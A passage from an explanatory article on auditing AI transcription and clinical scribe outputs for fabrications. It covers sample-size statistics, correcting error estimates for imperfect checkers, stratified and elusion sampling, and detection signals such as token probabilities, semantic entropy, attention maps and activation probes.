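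Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double reading, using simulated breast screening. In double reading, two people examined each image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person examined each image, and the time saved was used for extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then looked at whatever the first person had reported.

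In the experiment with simulated tumours, people working with planted targets probably found more of the real ones, but their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Their sensitivity was no better than with double reading, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Most participants were students, and only 14 did the initial screening. The reviewing rules also differed, which may account for some of the extra false alarms, because with planted targets a report stood if either of two reviewers agreed with it.

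A reviewer who has the recording and wrongly doubts a sentence in a transcript usually loses only the time it takes to replay a few seconds of audio, whereas a false alarm in breast screening can lead to more tests and frighten the patient. Planted errors that only make reviewers more willing to flag sentences could therefore be worthwhile for transcripts, even though they failed in Chen and Howe's experiment. But if the recording no longer exists, the reviewer can't easily settle the doubt and may delete something true.

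### From letter searches to transcripts

None of these experiments asked people to compare a text with its source. In the closest task in the review by Caruso and colleagues, people judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face. They missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback. In some other classification tasks without feedback, people counted more borderline cases as targets when real targets became rare, which is the opposite of what the low-prevalence effect predicts. Transcript reviewers who get no feedback might likewise start objecting to harmless wording as the software makes fewer errors.

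It's also unclear what counts as "rare" in a text. The scribe audit by Fox and colleagues found an error in 31.3% of notes, which makes errors far more common than guns in suitcases. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, only 1.47% of sentences contained an invention. The low-prevalence effect may be weak if people form their expectations note by note, but it could be strong if they form them sentence by sentence. Expectations may also depend on the type of error, as they seemed to with Ts and Os, so a clinician who often corrects drug names could still be unprepared for an invented examination.

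Unlike a letter T, an invented sentence has no distinctive shape to guide the eye. Planted errors might still teach people to check places such as the allergy line or a calendar date. They would help less with omissions, which leave nothing in the draft to look at.

Planted errors in transcripts and notes would be most useful if they got reviewers to open the source. Some police-report software plants an obviously absurd sentence in the draft, but a reviewer can catch that by skimming the text. Only a plausible error that contradicts the recording can test whether the reviewer listens to it. Such an error is dangerous if the reviewer misses it, so the software has to remove it before the note enters the record.

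## How many outputs must be audited, and what can the sample show?

Some errors get past even attentive reviewers. Comparing a sample of finished records with their sources gives an estimate of how many. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, recommends that medical practices pull a diverse sample of charts and compare the AI notes with what people said (interview in Shryock, 2025, *Are AI scribes safe?*). A practice can't do that if its scribe has deleted the audio.

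An organization that can't keep every recording may be able to keep a random fraction, if the law allows it. Suppose a group of clinics records 20,000 visits a month. Its software could keep a random 3%, or 600 recordings, until an auditor has compared them with the notes, and then delete them. The clinics would delete the other 97% as quickly as before.

The visits to audit have to be chosen at random. Nabla lets clinicians store the recording of a single visit, but they may do so mainly when a visit was unusual or they have already noticed a mistake, so those recordings wouldn't represent the rest. Clinicians also shouldn't know which visits the software has picked until they have signed the notes, or they may check those notes more carefully. Patients do need to know that the clinic may keep their recording, and some will refuse. The audit can't show the error rate for those patients,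 which could well be different.

It also helps to save the scribe's original draft. The draft shows how many errors the software made, and the signed note shows how many were left after the clinician's review.

### How large a sample?

Let *p* be the prevalence, the share of outputs that contain an error. An output picked at random is free of errors with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent outputs are all free of errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

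If 0.5% of outputs contain an error, a sample of 100 has a 39% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, 0.995ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.995, or 598 after rounding up. This assumes that the auditor never misses an error. If the auditor catches 60% of them, each output has a 0.3% chance of producing a detected error, and the sample must be at least 998.

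| Prevalence | Outputs for a 95% chance, perfect auditor | Outputs for a 95% chance, auditor who catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

If each comparison takes 15 minutes, 598 outputs take about 150 hours and 998 take about 250.

The total number of outputs hardly matters when it is large, so a hospital with a million notes needs about the same sample size as one with 50,000. A small batch needs a smaller sample, because each clean note the auditor checks makes the faulty ones a larger share of those left. For example, if 5 of 1,000 notes are faulty, auditing 450 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

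Measuring the error rate takes more work than finding one error. An auditor who finds exactly one error in 598 outputs can only say that the rate is probably between 0.004% and 0.93%. To estimate a rate of about *p* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, the auditor needs roughly *p*(1 − *p*)(1.96/*m*)² outputs. For a rate near 2% and a margin of one percentage point, the auditor needs about 753 outputs.

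### When the sample is clean

If the auditor finds nothing, the same formula gives an upper bound on the prevalence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 600 clean outputs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the prevalence is below 0.5%. In an organization that produces 100,000 notes a year, there could still be almost 500 faulty ones.

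Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that it also works for subgroups. If 30 of the 600 clean notes came from visits with an interpreter, the upper bound for those visits is 3/30, or 10%. The paper also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The bound here is 10% because there are so few notes, and the actual rate could be zero.

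*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, another guide to drug safety, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for adverse events when it reports none. The result of an audit also depends on how thorough the search was. If an auditor catches 60% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after 600 clean outputs rises from 0.5% to 3/(0.6 × 600), or 0.83%. An auditor who reads the notes without playing the recordings may never catch an invented aspirin allergy, in which case even a million clean notes would give no bound on the rate of such errors.

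### Auditors who miss errors or raise false alarms

An auditor can also flag outputs that are fine. Correcting the count for both kinds of mistake takes two numbers: the auditor's recall, which statisticians also call sensitivity, and the specificity, which is the share of error-free outputs that the auditor passes. The share of outputs flagged is

flagged = recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

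because it consists of real errors found and false alarms. Solving for the prevalence gives

*p* = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. In the hypothetical office with 1,000 transcripts, the check flagged 64, had a recall of 75% and passed 95% of the clean transcripts. The formula gives (0.064 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.014 / 0.70, or 2%, which matches the true prevalence.

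The estimate was so accurate because both rates were exactly right. If the office believed the check passed 94% of clean transcripts instead of 95%, the estimate would fall to 0.6%. When errors are rare, most flags can be false alarms, so a small mistake about the specificity changes the estimate a lot. The simplest remedy is to have a second person compare every flagged output with its source. If that removes the false alarms, the prevalence is the share of all outputs with confirmed errors, divided by the recall.

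The office would have to estimate the recall and specificity from outputs whose errors it already knows. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in these estimates. Suppose the office had measured the recall on 100 transcripts with known fabrications and the specificity on 200 clean ones. The interval around the 2% would then run from 0 to 6.4%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so any further effort should go into clean transcripts. Lee and colleagues recommend running a small pilot to find out which estimate adds more uncertainty before labelling the rest.

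The correction becomes useless when a checker barely does better than chance, because the estimate is unstable when recall and specificity add up to little more than 1 (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If a checker flags 30% of faulty outputs and 25% of clean ones, the correction divides by the difference between those rates, 0.05, so a change of one percentage point in the share of all outputs flagged moves the estimate by 20 points.

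Correcting for recall also fails when a checker with unknown recall flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that reported a 0% error rate for a batch of conversations with a transaction agent. A checker that raises no false alarms and finds no errors gets a corrected rate of zero whatever its recall, so the paper concludes that only independent human data can bound the true rate. It also warns against mixing units, such as using recall measured on sentences to correct a count of notes.

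Planting errors lets a researcher estimate an auditor's recall, though the estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Correcting for recall doesn't determine what should count as an error, which depends on the auditor's instructions, as the scribe audit showed.

### Notes that share a recording

The formulas so far treat every output as an independent draw. Several notes from one consultation aren't independent, because a slammed door or an ambiguous answer can produce the same error in all of them. In the extreme case, suppose an auditor checks 600 notes, four from each of 150 consultations, and any error affects all four, so the auditor has only 150 chances to find one. If 0.5% of consultations have an error, the chance of finding any is 53%, compared with 95% for 600 notes from separate consultations.

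In their audit of three scribes, Fox and colleagues used resampling to account for the dependence between notes from the same consultation. They drew whole consultations at random from their 142, with repeats allowed, recalculated the error rate, and did this 10,000 times to see how much it varied. The resulting interval for the share of notes with an error was 27.0% to 35.6%. Treating the notes as independent would have narrowed it to 27.6% to 35.3%. Because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 565 notes gave about as much precision as 450 independent ones.

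The loss in effective sample size was much greater for the 5,898 candidate errors that went to the panel of AI reviewers. The panel accepted 10.48% of them, with an interval of 8.9% to 12.1%. That interval is about twice as wide as it would be for independent candidates, so the 5,898 candidates gave about as much information as 1,400 independent ones. In one consultation, a single product attributed illnesses to the wrong relatives, which accounted for 18 of the 618 verified findings.

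An auditor who checks a fixed number of notes therefore learns more if each comes from a different consultation than if several come from the same one. Extra notes from the same consultation take less time to check, though, because the auditor has already listened to the recording. Notes can also resemble each other because they share a clinician, a microphone or a template, so an audit should cover many clinicians, microphones and templates.

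An auditor may need to apply this adjustment and the correction for missed errors together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review items were similar. On pairs with known answers, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then repeatedly resampled whole papers, randomly varying the model's recall and specificity each time. This method assumes that the model was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs. That would be doubtful for transcripts, because auditors probably miss more errors in noisy recordings.

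### Accents, noise and speech disorders

A plain random sample can miss errors that are concentrated in a small group. Suppose 5% of an organization's 100,000 recordings are of people with a speech disorder, and 1.2% of the transcripts from this group contain a fabrication. A random sample of 600 would include about 30 transcripts from the group, with a 30% chance that at least one contains a fabrication. In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the recordings into groups and draws from each separately. With 300 transcripts from this group and 300 from everyone else, the chance rises to 97%.

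The auditor then has to weight the results by the size of each group. If the audit finds four fabrications among the 300 speakers with a disorder and one among the other 300, the overall rate is 5% × 4/300 + 95% × 1/300, or 0.38%. Dividing five by 600 would give 0.83%, more than twice as much. Stratifying also makes the estimate for the majority less precise, because it now depends on 300 transcripts instead of about 570.

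The 1.2% in this example comes from *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. In October 2023, the researchers ran 6,185 segments of interview speech through six commercial services. The speakers were 321 people with aphasia and 216 without. The researchers confirmed invented text in 56 transcripts, all by Whisper. Of these, 53 were from speakers with aphasia, or 1.2% of that group's segments. The other three were 0.2% of the segments from speakers without aphasia.

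An organization often won't know which speakers have a speech disorder, but it can stratify its audit sample by pauses and background noise, which software can measure before anyone listens. In Mei and colleagues' statistical model, having aphasia multiplied the odds of a fabrication by about 4.5, and each additional ten percentage points of the recording without speech multiplied them by about 1.24.

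The study mainly aimed to compare two ways of auditing. In the usual, expert-driven audit, researchers choose one rule for tidying the transcripts, compare two broad groups and report a single score, the word error rate. In the community-driven audit that Mei and colleagues propose, the people whose speech is transcribed help decide what a correct transcript looks like. The researchers surveyed seven members of an aphasia group at Boston University. Six of them chose between ways of writing a sentence with several false starts, and all six preferred the most condensed version, "He wanted to, they were having a ball."

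This choice changed which system did better on speakers with aphasia. Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service when the researchers did little tidying, but Amazon's did better when they removed fillers, fragments and repetitions, as the six had preferred. A speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery may want every repetition, so the right transcript depends on its use as well as on the speaker. Seven people from one group also can't represent everyone with aphasia.

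Dividing the speakers into smaller groups changed the ranking too. On average, the services got 11.7% of words wrong for people with anomic aphasia, a mild form, and 30.5% for people with global aphasia, the most severe. Whisper ranked third of the six services for the anomic group and last for the global group. But the global group's 97 recordings came from only 12 speakers, so its figures are much less certain than they would be with 97 different speakers.

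Mei and colleagues probably missed the most deceptive inventions. They used automatic scores to pick out the 1,198 recordings whose transcripts differed most from the human versions, and reviewed only those by hand. Of the 56 inventions they found, 35 involved text in another language and 16 involved captions or website text. Only two plausibly continued what the speaker had said. An otherwise accurate transcript with a short, plausible invention would rarely have scored badly enough for them to review it, so they give their overall rate of 0.9% as a lower bound.

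### What the filter let through

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the case, and software helps sort through what may be millions of them. Lawyers can check the discarded documents with an elusion test, in which someone reviews a random sample to see how many relevant ones the search missed. The law firm Sidley describes a 2023 case in which the sample included both documents that matched no search term and documents that reviewers had rejected. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* (2018) reports on a court that required the test for an ordinary keyword search.

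The same test would have worked for the aphasia study. If Mei and colleagues had sampled 300 of the 4,987 recordings they didn't review and found no inventions, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 50 on the number of unreviewed recordings with inventions.

Auditors can also sample unflagged outputs to estimate the recall of an automated check, the share of fabricated outputs it catches. Suppose a check flags 6,400 of 100,000 transcripts, and people confirm that 1,500 of these contain fabrications. An auditor then compares 600 of the 93,600 unflagged transcripts with their recordings and finds fabrications in three. At that rate, the check missed about 470 transcripts with fabrications. It therefore caught 1,500 of roughly 1,970, a recall of 76%.

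But three errors are very little evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged transcripts with a fabrication runs from 0.10% to 1.45%, so recall could be anywhere between 52% and 94%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors for advertising a sample's margin of error as though it applied to recall. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399", which arose because a sample of 2,399 documents gives a margin of two percentage points for the discarded pile.

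An elusion test can also go wrong if people draw the sample from the wrong set of documents. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave LLP published a comparison of two ways of sorting about 45,000 documents. In one, software chose documents for a team of 24 reviewers and learned from their decisions. An elusion test of the documents the software had discarded found nothing relevant, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, and by that measure recall was 64%.

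ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* quotes the study's explanation that the team had looked at many of the relevant documents and wrongly rejected them. The elusion test couldn't find those documents because they weren't in the software's discard pile. Several American courts have therefore required samples from three piles: documents that reviewers accepted, documents they rejected and documents nobody reviewed. An auditor of AI transcripts should likewise sample both the alerts that a reviewer dismissed and the transcripts that raised no alert. A single random sample from the entire collection would cover everything, and *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, recommends this for reviews that combine several methods.

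The 64% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way because it depends on the 73 documents that the expert judged relevant in a sample of 1,000. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert also reclassified ten documents as relevant after reading an AI system's reasons, so his original review may have missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents. Nobody tested whether the AI's reasons had corrected him or merely persuaded him. An auditor of AI notes can avoid this problem by listening to the recording and judging the notes before seeing any AI explanation.

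### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Sometimes an organization doesn't need to know the exact error rate, only whether a batch is good enough to use. Manufacturers settle this by acceptance sampling: they inspect a sample from each batch and accept the batch if the sample has no more than a set number of defects. A plan has to balance the risk of accepting a bad batch against the risk of rejecting a good one. Here are two plans that an archive might use for a large batch of transcripts, with the chance that each would accept it:

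| True error rate | Check 300, accept if none are faulty | Check 473, accept if at most one is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

Both plans accept a batch with a 1% error rate only 5% of the time. But the plan with the smaller sample would reject about a quarter of the batches with a 0.1% error rate, which the archive might consider good. The 173 extra checks in the larger sample reduce this to 8%.

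A factory can hold a batch while a sample is inspected, then inspect or return the whole batch if the sample fails. An archive can do the same with its transcripts, but a clinic usually can't, because doctors may need the notes within hours. A failed sample is mainly a reason for a clinic to recheck the notes whose recordings still exist and to stop using the software until the vendor fixes it.

A batch should also come from one production process, which for AI output means one version of the software. This can be hard to arrange. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes they audited, so they could record only the dates of their runs. A clean sample from June is weak evidence about notes from August if the vendor may have changed the model in July.

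### Combining human and machine labels

A person may need weeks to audit 500 transcripts, while an automated checker can label 10,000 overnight but makes more mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of label in a way that is valid however poor the checker is. The estimate for an error rate is

(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*Xⱼ*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Yᵢ* − *f*(*Xᵢ*))

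Here *f*(*X*) is 1 if the checker flags transcript *X* and 0 if it doesn't, and *Y* is 1 if the human auditor finds an error and 0 otherwise. The first term is the share of the *N* unaudited transcripts that the checker flags. The second term corrects that share using the average difference between the checker's labels and the auditor's on the *n* audited transcripts.

Suppose the checker flags 6.8% of 10,000 unaudited transcripts. A person has audited another 500 and found fabrications in 12 (2.4%), while the checker flagged 30 of the same 500 (6.0%). The checker's rate in the audited sample is 3.6 points too high, so the estimated fabrication rate for the 10,000 is 6.8% − 3.6%, or 3.2%.

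The 3.2% estimate may be no better than the auditor's own 2.4%. If the checker's 30 flags included 9 of the 12 fabrications and 21 false alarms, the 3.2% has a margin of about 2.0 points, compared with 1.3 for the 2.4%, because the false alarms added more noise than the extra transcripts removed. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the checker's labels by a number λ, which is close to zero for a poor checker. The best λ here is about 0.28, which gives an estimate of 2.4% + 0.28 × (6.8% − 6.0%), or 2.6%, with a margin of 1.2 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the checker is biased.

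Narrowing the margin by a tenth of a point hardly justifies the trouble, but a better checker would narrow it substantially. If it flagged 10 of the 12 fabrications and only two clean transcripts, the original formula would give a margin of about 0.8 points. Without the checker, the auditor would have to check almost 1,300 transcripts to get that precision.

The method assumes that the human labels are correct. If the auditor misses 40% of the fabrications, the estimate will leave them out too. The audited transcripts also have to be a random sample from the same population as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the result can be biased if, for example, the audited transcripts predate a change in the mix of patients. The correction based on recall and specificity avoids this problem as long as both rates stay the same, but they may change if the new recordings are noisier or a software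 update introduces errors that the checker can't recognize. Auditing a small new sample each month is safer than relying on old labels.

### The records outside the sample

An audit can sometimes help find errors outside the sample. If auditors find an invented physical examination in the note of a telephone call, the organization can search all its telephone notes for examination sections and correct those too. This works because the error leaves a pattern that software can detect.

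An invented aspirin allergy leaves no such pattern, since many notes correctly list the same allergy. Suppose 500 of an organization's 100,000 notes contain such a fabrication. If the auditor misses nothing, an audit of 598 notes has a 95% chance of finding at least one and will find three on average. The organization can correct the fabrications it finds and estimate how many others there are, but the audit doesn't show which of the remaining 99,402 notes contain them.

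## Which signals from the system itself reveal a fabrication?

To find fabrications outside an audit sample without opening every source, a reviewer needs a signal on each output that tends to differ between supported and invented text. The system that wrote the output is an obvious source, since it calculates many numbers to produce each word, but most products don't provide them.

### Token probabilities

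The cheapest signal is the probability that the decoder gave each token it wrote. Software usually averages the logarithms of these probabilities over a segment. Suppose a recogniser writes a ten-token sentence that includes a drug name obscured by a slammed door. It gave the drug a probability of 30% and the other nine tokens 98% each. The average is

(9 × ln 0.98 + ln 0.30) / 10 = (−0.18 − 1.20) / 10 = −0.14

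Ten tokens at 87% each would give the same average log-probability. A correct sentence with every token at 85% averages −0.16, so it scores slightly worse than the sentence with the guess. In a 50-token segment, the guess would lower the average only to −0.04.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports the same pattern in real text, where a language model's uncertainty is close to zero at most tokens and rises sharply at a few. Scoring each word therefore makes more sense than scoring each segment. *Pisets* (2026), a transcription system for lectures and interviews, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each word and marks words below a threshold as uncertain. Some of these marks will be false alarms, because Whisper can write one spoken word in several ways, such as "cat" or "Cat", and divides the probability among them.

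A more serious problem is that an invented word can have a high probability. The decoder's probability depends on how well a word follows the text so far and how well it fits the sound, but it doesn't show which of these made it high. In the earlier example, a patient clearly said "aspirin" after "I'm allergic to", and the decoder gave it about 93%. Suppose another patient says, "I can't have amoxicillin because I'm allergic to", and a door slams over the next word. The text alone might make "penicillin" 95% likely, so this guess would score higher than the clearly spoken "aspirin".

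Token probability measures the model's confidence in the wording, but someone using the output needs to know whether the source supports that wording. In principle, a developer could test this by running the decoder again with the audio for a given word blanked out. If "aspirin" was actually spoken, its probability would fall, say from 93% to 20%, while a fabricated "penicillin" would stay at 95% because the sound had contributed nothing to it.

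Conversely, the wording of a summary may have a low probability even when the fact is well supported, because a summarizer can express the same fact in dozens of ways.

### Whisper's built-in thresholds

Whisper's standard software already uses token probability, along with two other numbers. One is the compression ratio, the length of the text divided by its length after gzip compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio suggests a loop. Under the rules in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, the software transcribes a segment again with more randomness, up to five times, if the ratio is above 2.4 or the average log-probability is below −1.

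The other number is the no-speech probability. The software treats a segment as silence if this is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1 (a typical token probability of 37%). According to the paper, both conditions are needed because the no-speech probability wasn't reliable enough alone. A fluent fabrication can therefore stay in the transcript despite a high no-speech probability, because its average log-probability is above −1. The compression ratio doesn't help either, unless the fabrication is repetitive.

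Aparin and colleagues tested these two silence thresholds on 26,963 clips of noise and other sounds. With Whisper large-v3, 86.9% of the clips passed as speech. In a subset without clips labeled as music or human sounds, 73.6% still passed. These tests used isolated sounds, so the percentages don't measure how often the thresholds fail in a consultation.

Changing the no-speech threshold helps some versions of Whisper much more than others. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* tested this on three collections of non-speech sounds and on audiobook recordings. For Whisper medium, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 cut the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 29.5% to 13.1%, while the share of audiobook clips wrongly rejected rose from 0.14% to 0.80%. For large-v3, lowering it to 0.5 cut the share of non-speech clips with invented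 text only slightly, from about 47% to 46%.

The researchers got a much larger improvement by editing the decoder's internal activations, which raised the no-speech probability on noise. Large-v3 then invented text on about 4% of the non-speech clips, but it also rejected 2.9% of the clear audiobook clips and 1.4% of the harder ones. The researchers suggest flagging uncertain segments for review instead of deleting them.

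A separate speech detector can remove silence before Whisper receives the recording, but the transcript will then omit any speech the detector misses. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), OpenAI's Whisper-1 service wrote text for all ten clips without speech, and for none of them when a detector called Silero first removed the parts it classed as non-speech. But Silero recognised only 37% of short stretches of whispering as speech. Another detector, TEN, recognised 79%, though it was also more likely to class background talk as speech. A transcript with no invented text could therefore still omit an embarrassing symptom that a patient whispered.

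### Disagreement among repeated samples

If the system is guessing, it may produce different text on the next run. Koenecke and colleagues therefore ran each clip through Whisper twice and looked for differences. This method requires the system to choose its words with some randomness, because otherwise every run may produce the same text.

Comparing exact words isn't enough for summaries, where "allergic to aspirin" and "aspirin allergy" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The software generates *K* answers and puts two in the same group if a language-inference model judges that each implies the other. If *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

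*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

Suppose a scribe processes the recording with the slammed door ten times. Four of the notes list a penicillin allergy, two list an aspirin allergy, and the other four each list a different drug. The semantic entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 ln 0.1), or 1.61, out of a maximum of ln 10, or 2.30. If all ten notes listed an aspirin allergy, even in different words, the entropy would be zero.

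A review called *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends the method as a safety gate, noting that it detected errors better than token-level confidence did. But a low score shows only that the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to catch arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and not errors that a model makes consistently. (Confusingly, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word for wrong answers that persist however someone rewords the question.)

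Models often repeat the same error, at least when they answer questions from memory. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that stayed the same across samples were wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one (50% for guessing). Semantic entropy scored 58%, while classifiers trained on the models' internal activations scored 77–92%. *HACK* (2025) found even more high-certainty errors at a lower sampling temperature, which makes output less random.

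Scribes probably make consistent errors too. If a template heading leads a summarizer to invent an examination, it may do so in all ten notes. Repeating only the summary step also misses the recogniser's guesses. If the recogniser runs once and guesses "aspirin", ten summaries of that transcript will all list aspirin, and the entropy will be zero. Catching that guess requires rerunning the recogniser on the audio, which takes about ten times as much computing.

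### Confidence stated in words

A user can also ask a language model how sure it is of an answer. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the reply is also generated text and may not reflect the probabilities behind the original answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites a study in which stated confidence was higher than accuracy in every model tested.

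A model's confidence ratings could be useful even if they were too high. If a model gave 99% for supported entries and 90% for invented ones that were right only half the time, a reviewer could check the 90% entries first. But a summarizer that receives only a transcript can't judge whether it matches the recording. If asked about the aspirin allergy, it could correctly answer that the transcript states it clearly.

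### Attention to the sound

Speech models also produce attention weights, which show how heavily the model draws on each part of its input as it writes each token. When transcription goes well, the attention of some of the model's heads moves steadily through the recording. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) shows an invented transcript in which one head's attention stayed near the start of the audio.

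They turned such patterns into four measurements, including the share of attention that goes to the sound rather than to the text already written. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on 40,000 transcripts of European Parliament speeches from the VoxPopuli collection. They tested it with two speech language models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, on real speech from other VoxPopuli recordings and from CALLHOME, a collection of telephone conversations.

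The table gives PR-AUC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A detector that guesses at random scores about equal to the prevalence, roughly 3% for VoxPopuli and 16–21% for CALLHOME. Each attention score is for the version that used all four measurements.

| Model and recordings | Best baseline from token uncertainty | Attention detector |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral-3B, VoxPopuli | 44% | 69% |
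| Qwen-2-Audio, VoxPopuli | 49% | 58% |
| Voxtral-3B, CALLHOME | 59% | 55% |
| Qwen-2-Audio, CALLHOME | 69% | 61% |

Attention was the better signal on speeches like those in the training data, but token uncertainty did better on the CALLHOME telephone calls. A smaller version of the detector, with 99 measurements, raised Voxtral's score on those calls to 64%. The threshold also stopped working with Qwen-2-Audio, where the full detector flagged 76% of the calls although only 21% were labeled as containing an invention. Detectors trained on transcription were little better than guessing on speech translation.

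A program assigned the labels by comparing each transcript with a human reference. On the 1,950 examples that people had checked, 98% of its hallucination labels were correct, but it found only 44% of the hallucinations. The evidence that the detectors work therefore comes mostly from transcripts that differ drastically from the reference. A single invented drug name would seldom make a transcript differ that much.

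Attention may also look normal when a slamming door drowns out a drug name and the recogniser guesses it. The model can attend to exactly the right half-second of audio even if that audio contains nothing to distinguish aspirin from penicillin.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a clip contains speech, from a model's internal activations. The 2025 study *Beyond Transcription* trained probes on Whisper large-v3 using 400 clips of speech and 400 of noise and other non-speech sounds. The researchers focused on non-speech sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. The probes used the decoder's activations at the final token and separated speech from non-speech perfectly at layers 10 to 28 of 32. The activations therefore contained the information needed to reject the non-speech clips, even though the decoder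 produced confident text.

This experiment tested an easy version of the problem. Every clip was either speech or not, and the two kinds came from different collections, so differences in recording quality may have helped the probe tell them apart. In the chest-pain consultation, one segment may contain an inaudible answer between stretches of clear speech, so a probe that correctly classifies the segment as speech wouldn't reveal that the system guessed the answer.

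The same study trained other probes to tell Whisper's perfect transcripts from its worst ones. They were right 93.4% of the time on audiobooks and 88.1% on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The recordings were real speech, but the test left out every transcript between perfect and worst, including any that were accurate except for one short invention. Probes on Qwen2-Audio did worse, at 70.2% on audiobooks and 83.6% on Common Voice.

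Probes can also fail on unfamiliar sounds. Aparin and colleagues trained probes on Whisper's encoder to predict which non-speech clips would get past the built-in thresholds. For large-v3, probes trained on one small noise collection averaged an AUC of only 56% on another. Training on several collections raised the average AUC to 77% on the combined test set.

### A comparison on real speech

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these signals on Whisper large-v3, using HALAS, the collection of earnings-call recordings in which people had marked the invented words. One signal came from a probe, a small neural network that read the decoder's activations at every token instead of only the last. Others were measurements of the text, including characters per second, repetition, and how improbable the text was according to another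 language model.

Some detectors also received a correct human transcript, which a clinic wouldn't have. The scores are F1 scores, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high.

| Detector | Needs a correct transcript? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's three built-in numbers | No | 23.6% |
| Language model reading the text | No | 32.8% |
| Text measurements | No | 37.7% |
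| Probe on the decoder | No | 62.1% |
| Language model comparing two texts | Yes | 58.7% |
| Text measurements | Yes | 62.8% |
| Text measurements and probe combined | Yes | 68.3% |

Whisper's three built-in numbers had an F1 of only 23.6%. Flagging every transcript would have scored higher, at about 26%, because the reported scores imply that about 15% of the test transcripts contained invented text. A different cutoff might have improved the 23.6%, but Whisper's own software relies on these three numbers.

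The probe did almost as well without a correct transcript as the text measurements did with one. It found 66.7% of the fabrications, and 58.1% of its alerts were right. The paper's F1 of 65.5% comes from cross-validation on the training data. Without a correct transcript, no single text measurement was much use. Characters per second had the highest AUC, at 68.2%, while checking for repetition was no better than guessing.

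The probe, the text measurements and the language model all missed the same 12% of inventions, although the last two had a correct transcript. Nearly all of these were single words such as "was" or "the". They are mostly harmless, but an invented "no" before "chest pain" would reverse the meaning. The probe did better on longer clips, finding 75% of the inventions in those over eight seconds.

Researchers often test detectors on artificial noise, which can produce misleading scores. Barański and colleagues trained a simpler probe on the earnings calls. It scored an F1 of 53.1% on other calls and 72.4% on clean speech with noise added, which they took as evidence that real speech is harder. But the scores imply that about 46% of the noisy transcripts contained an invention, compared with 15% for the calls. Flagging every noisy transcript would score an F1 of 63%, so the gap doesn't show that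 the probe was better at detecting inventions in artificial noise.

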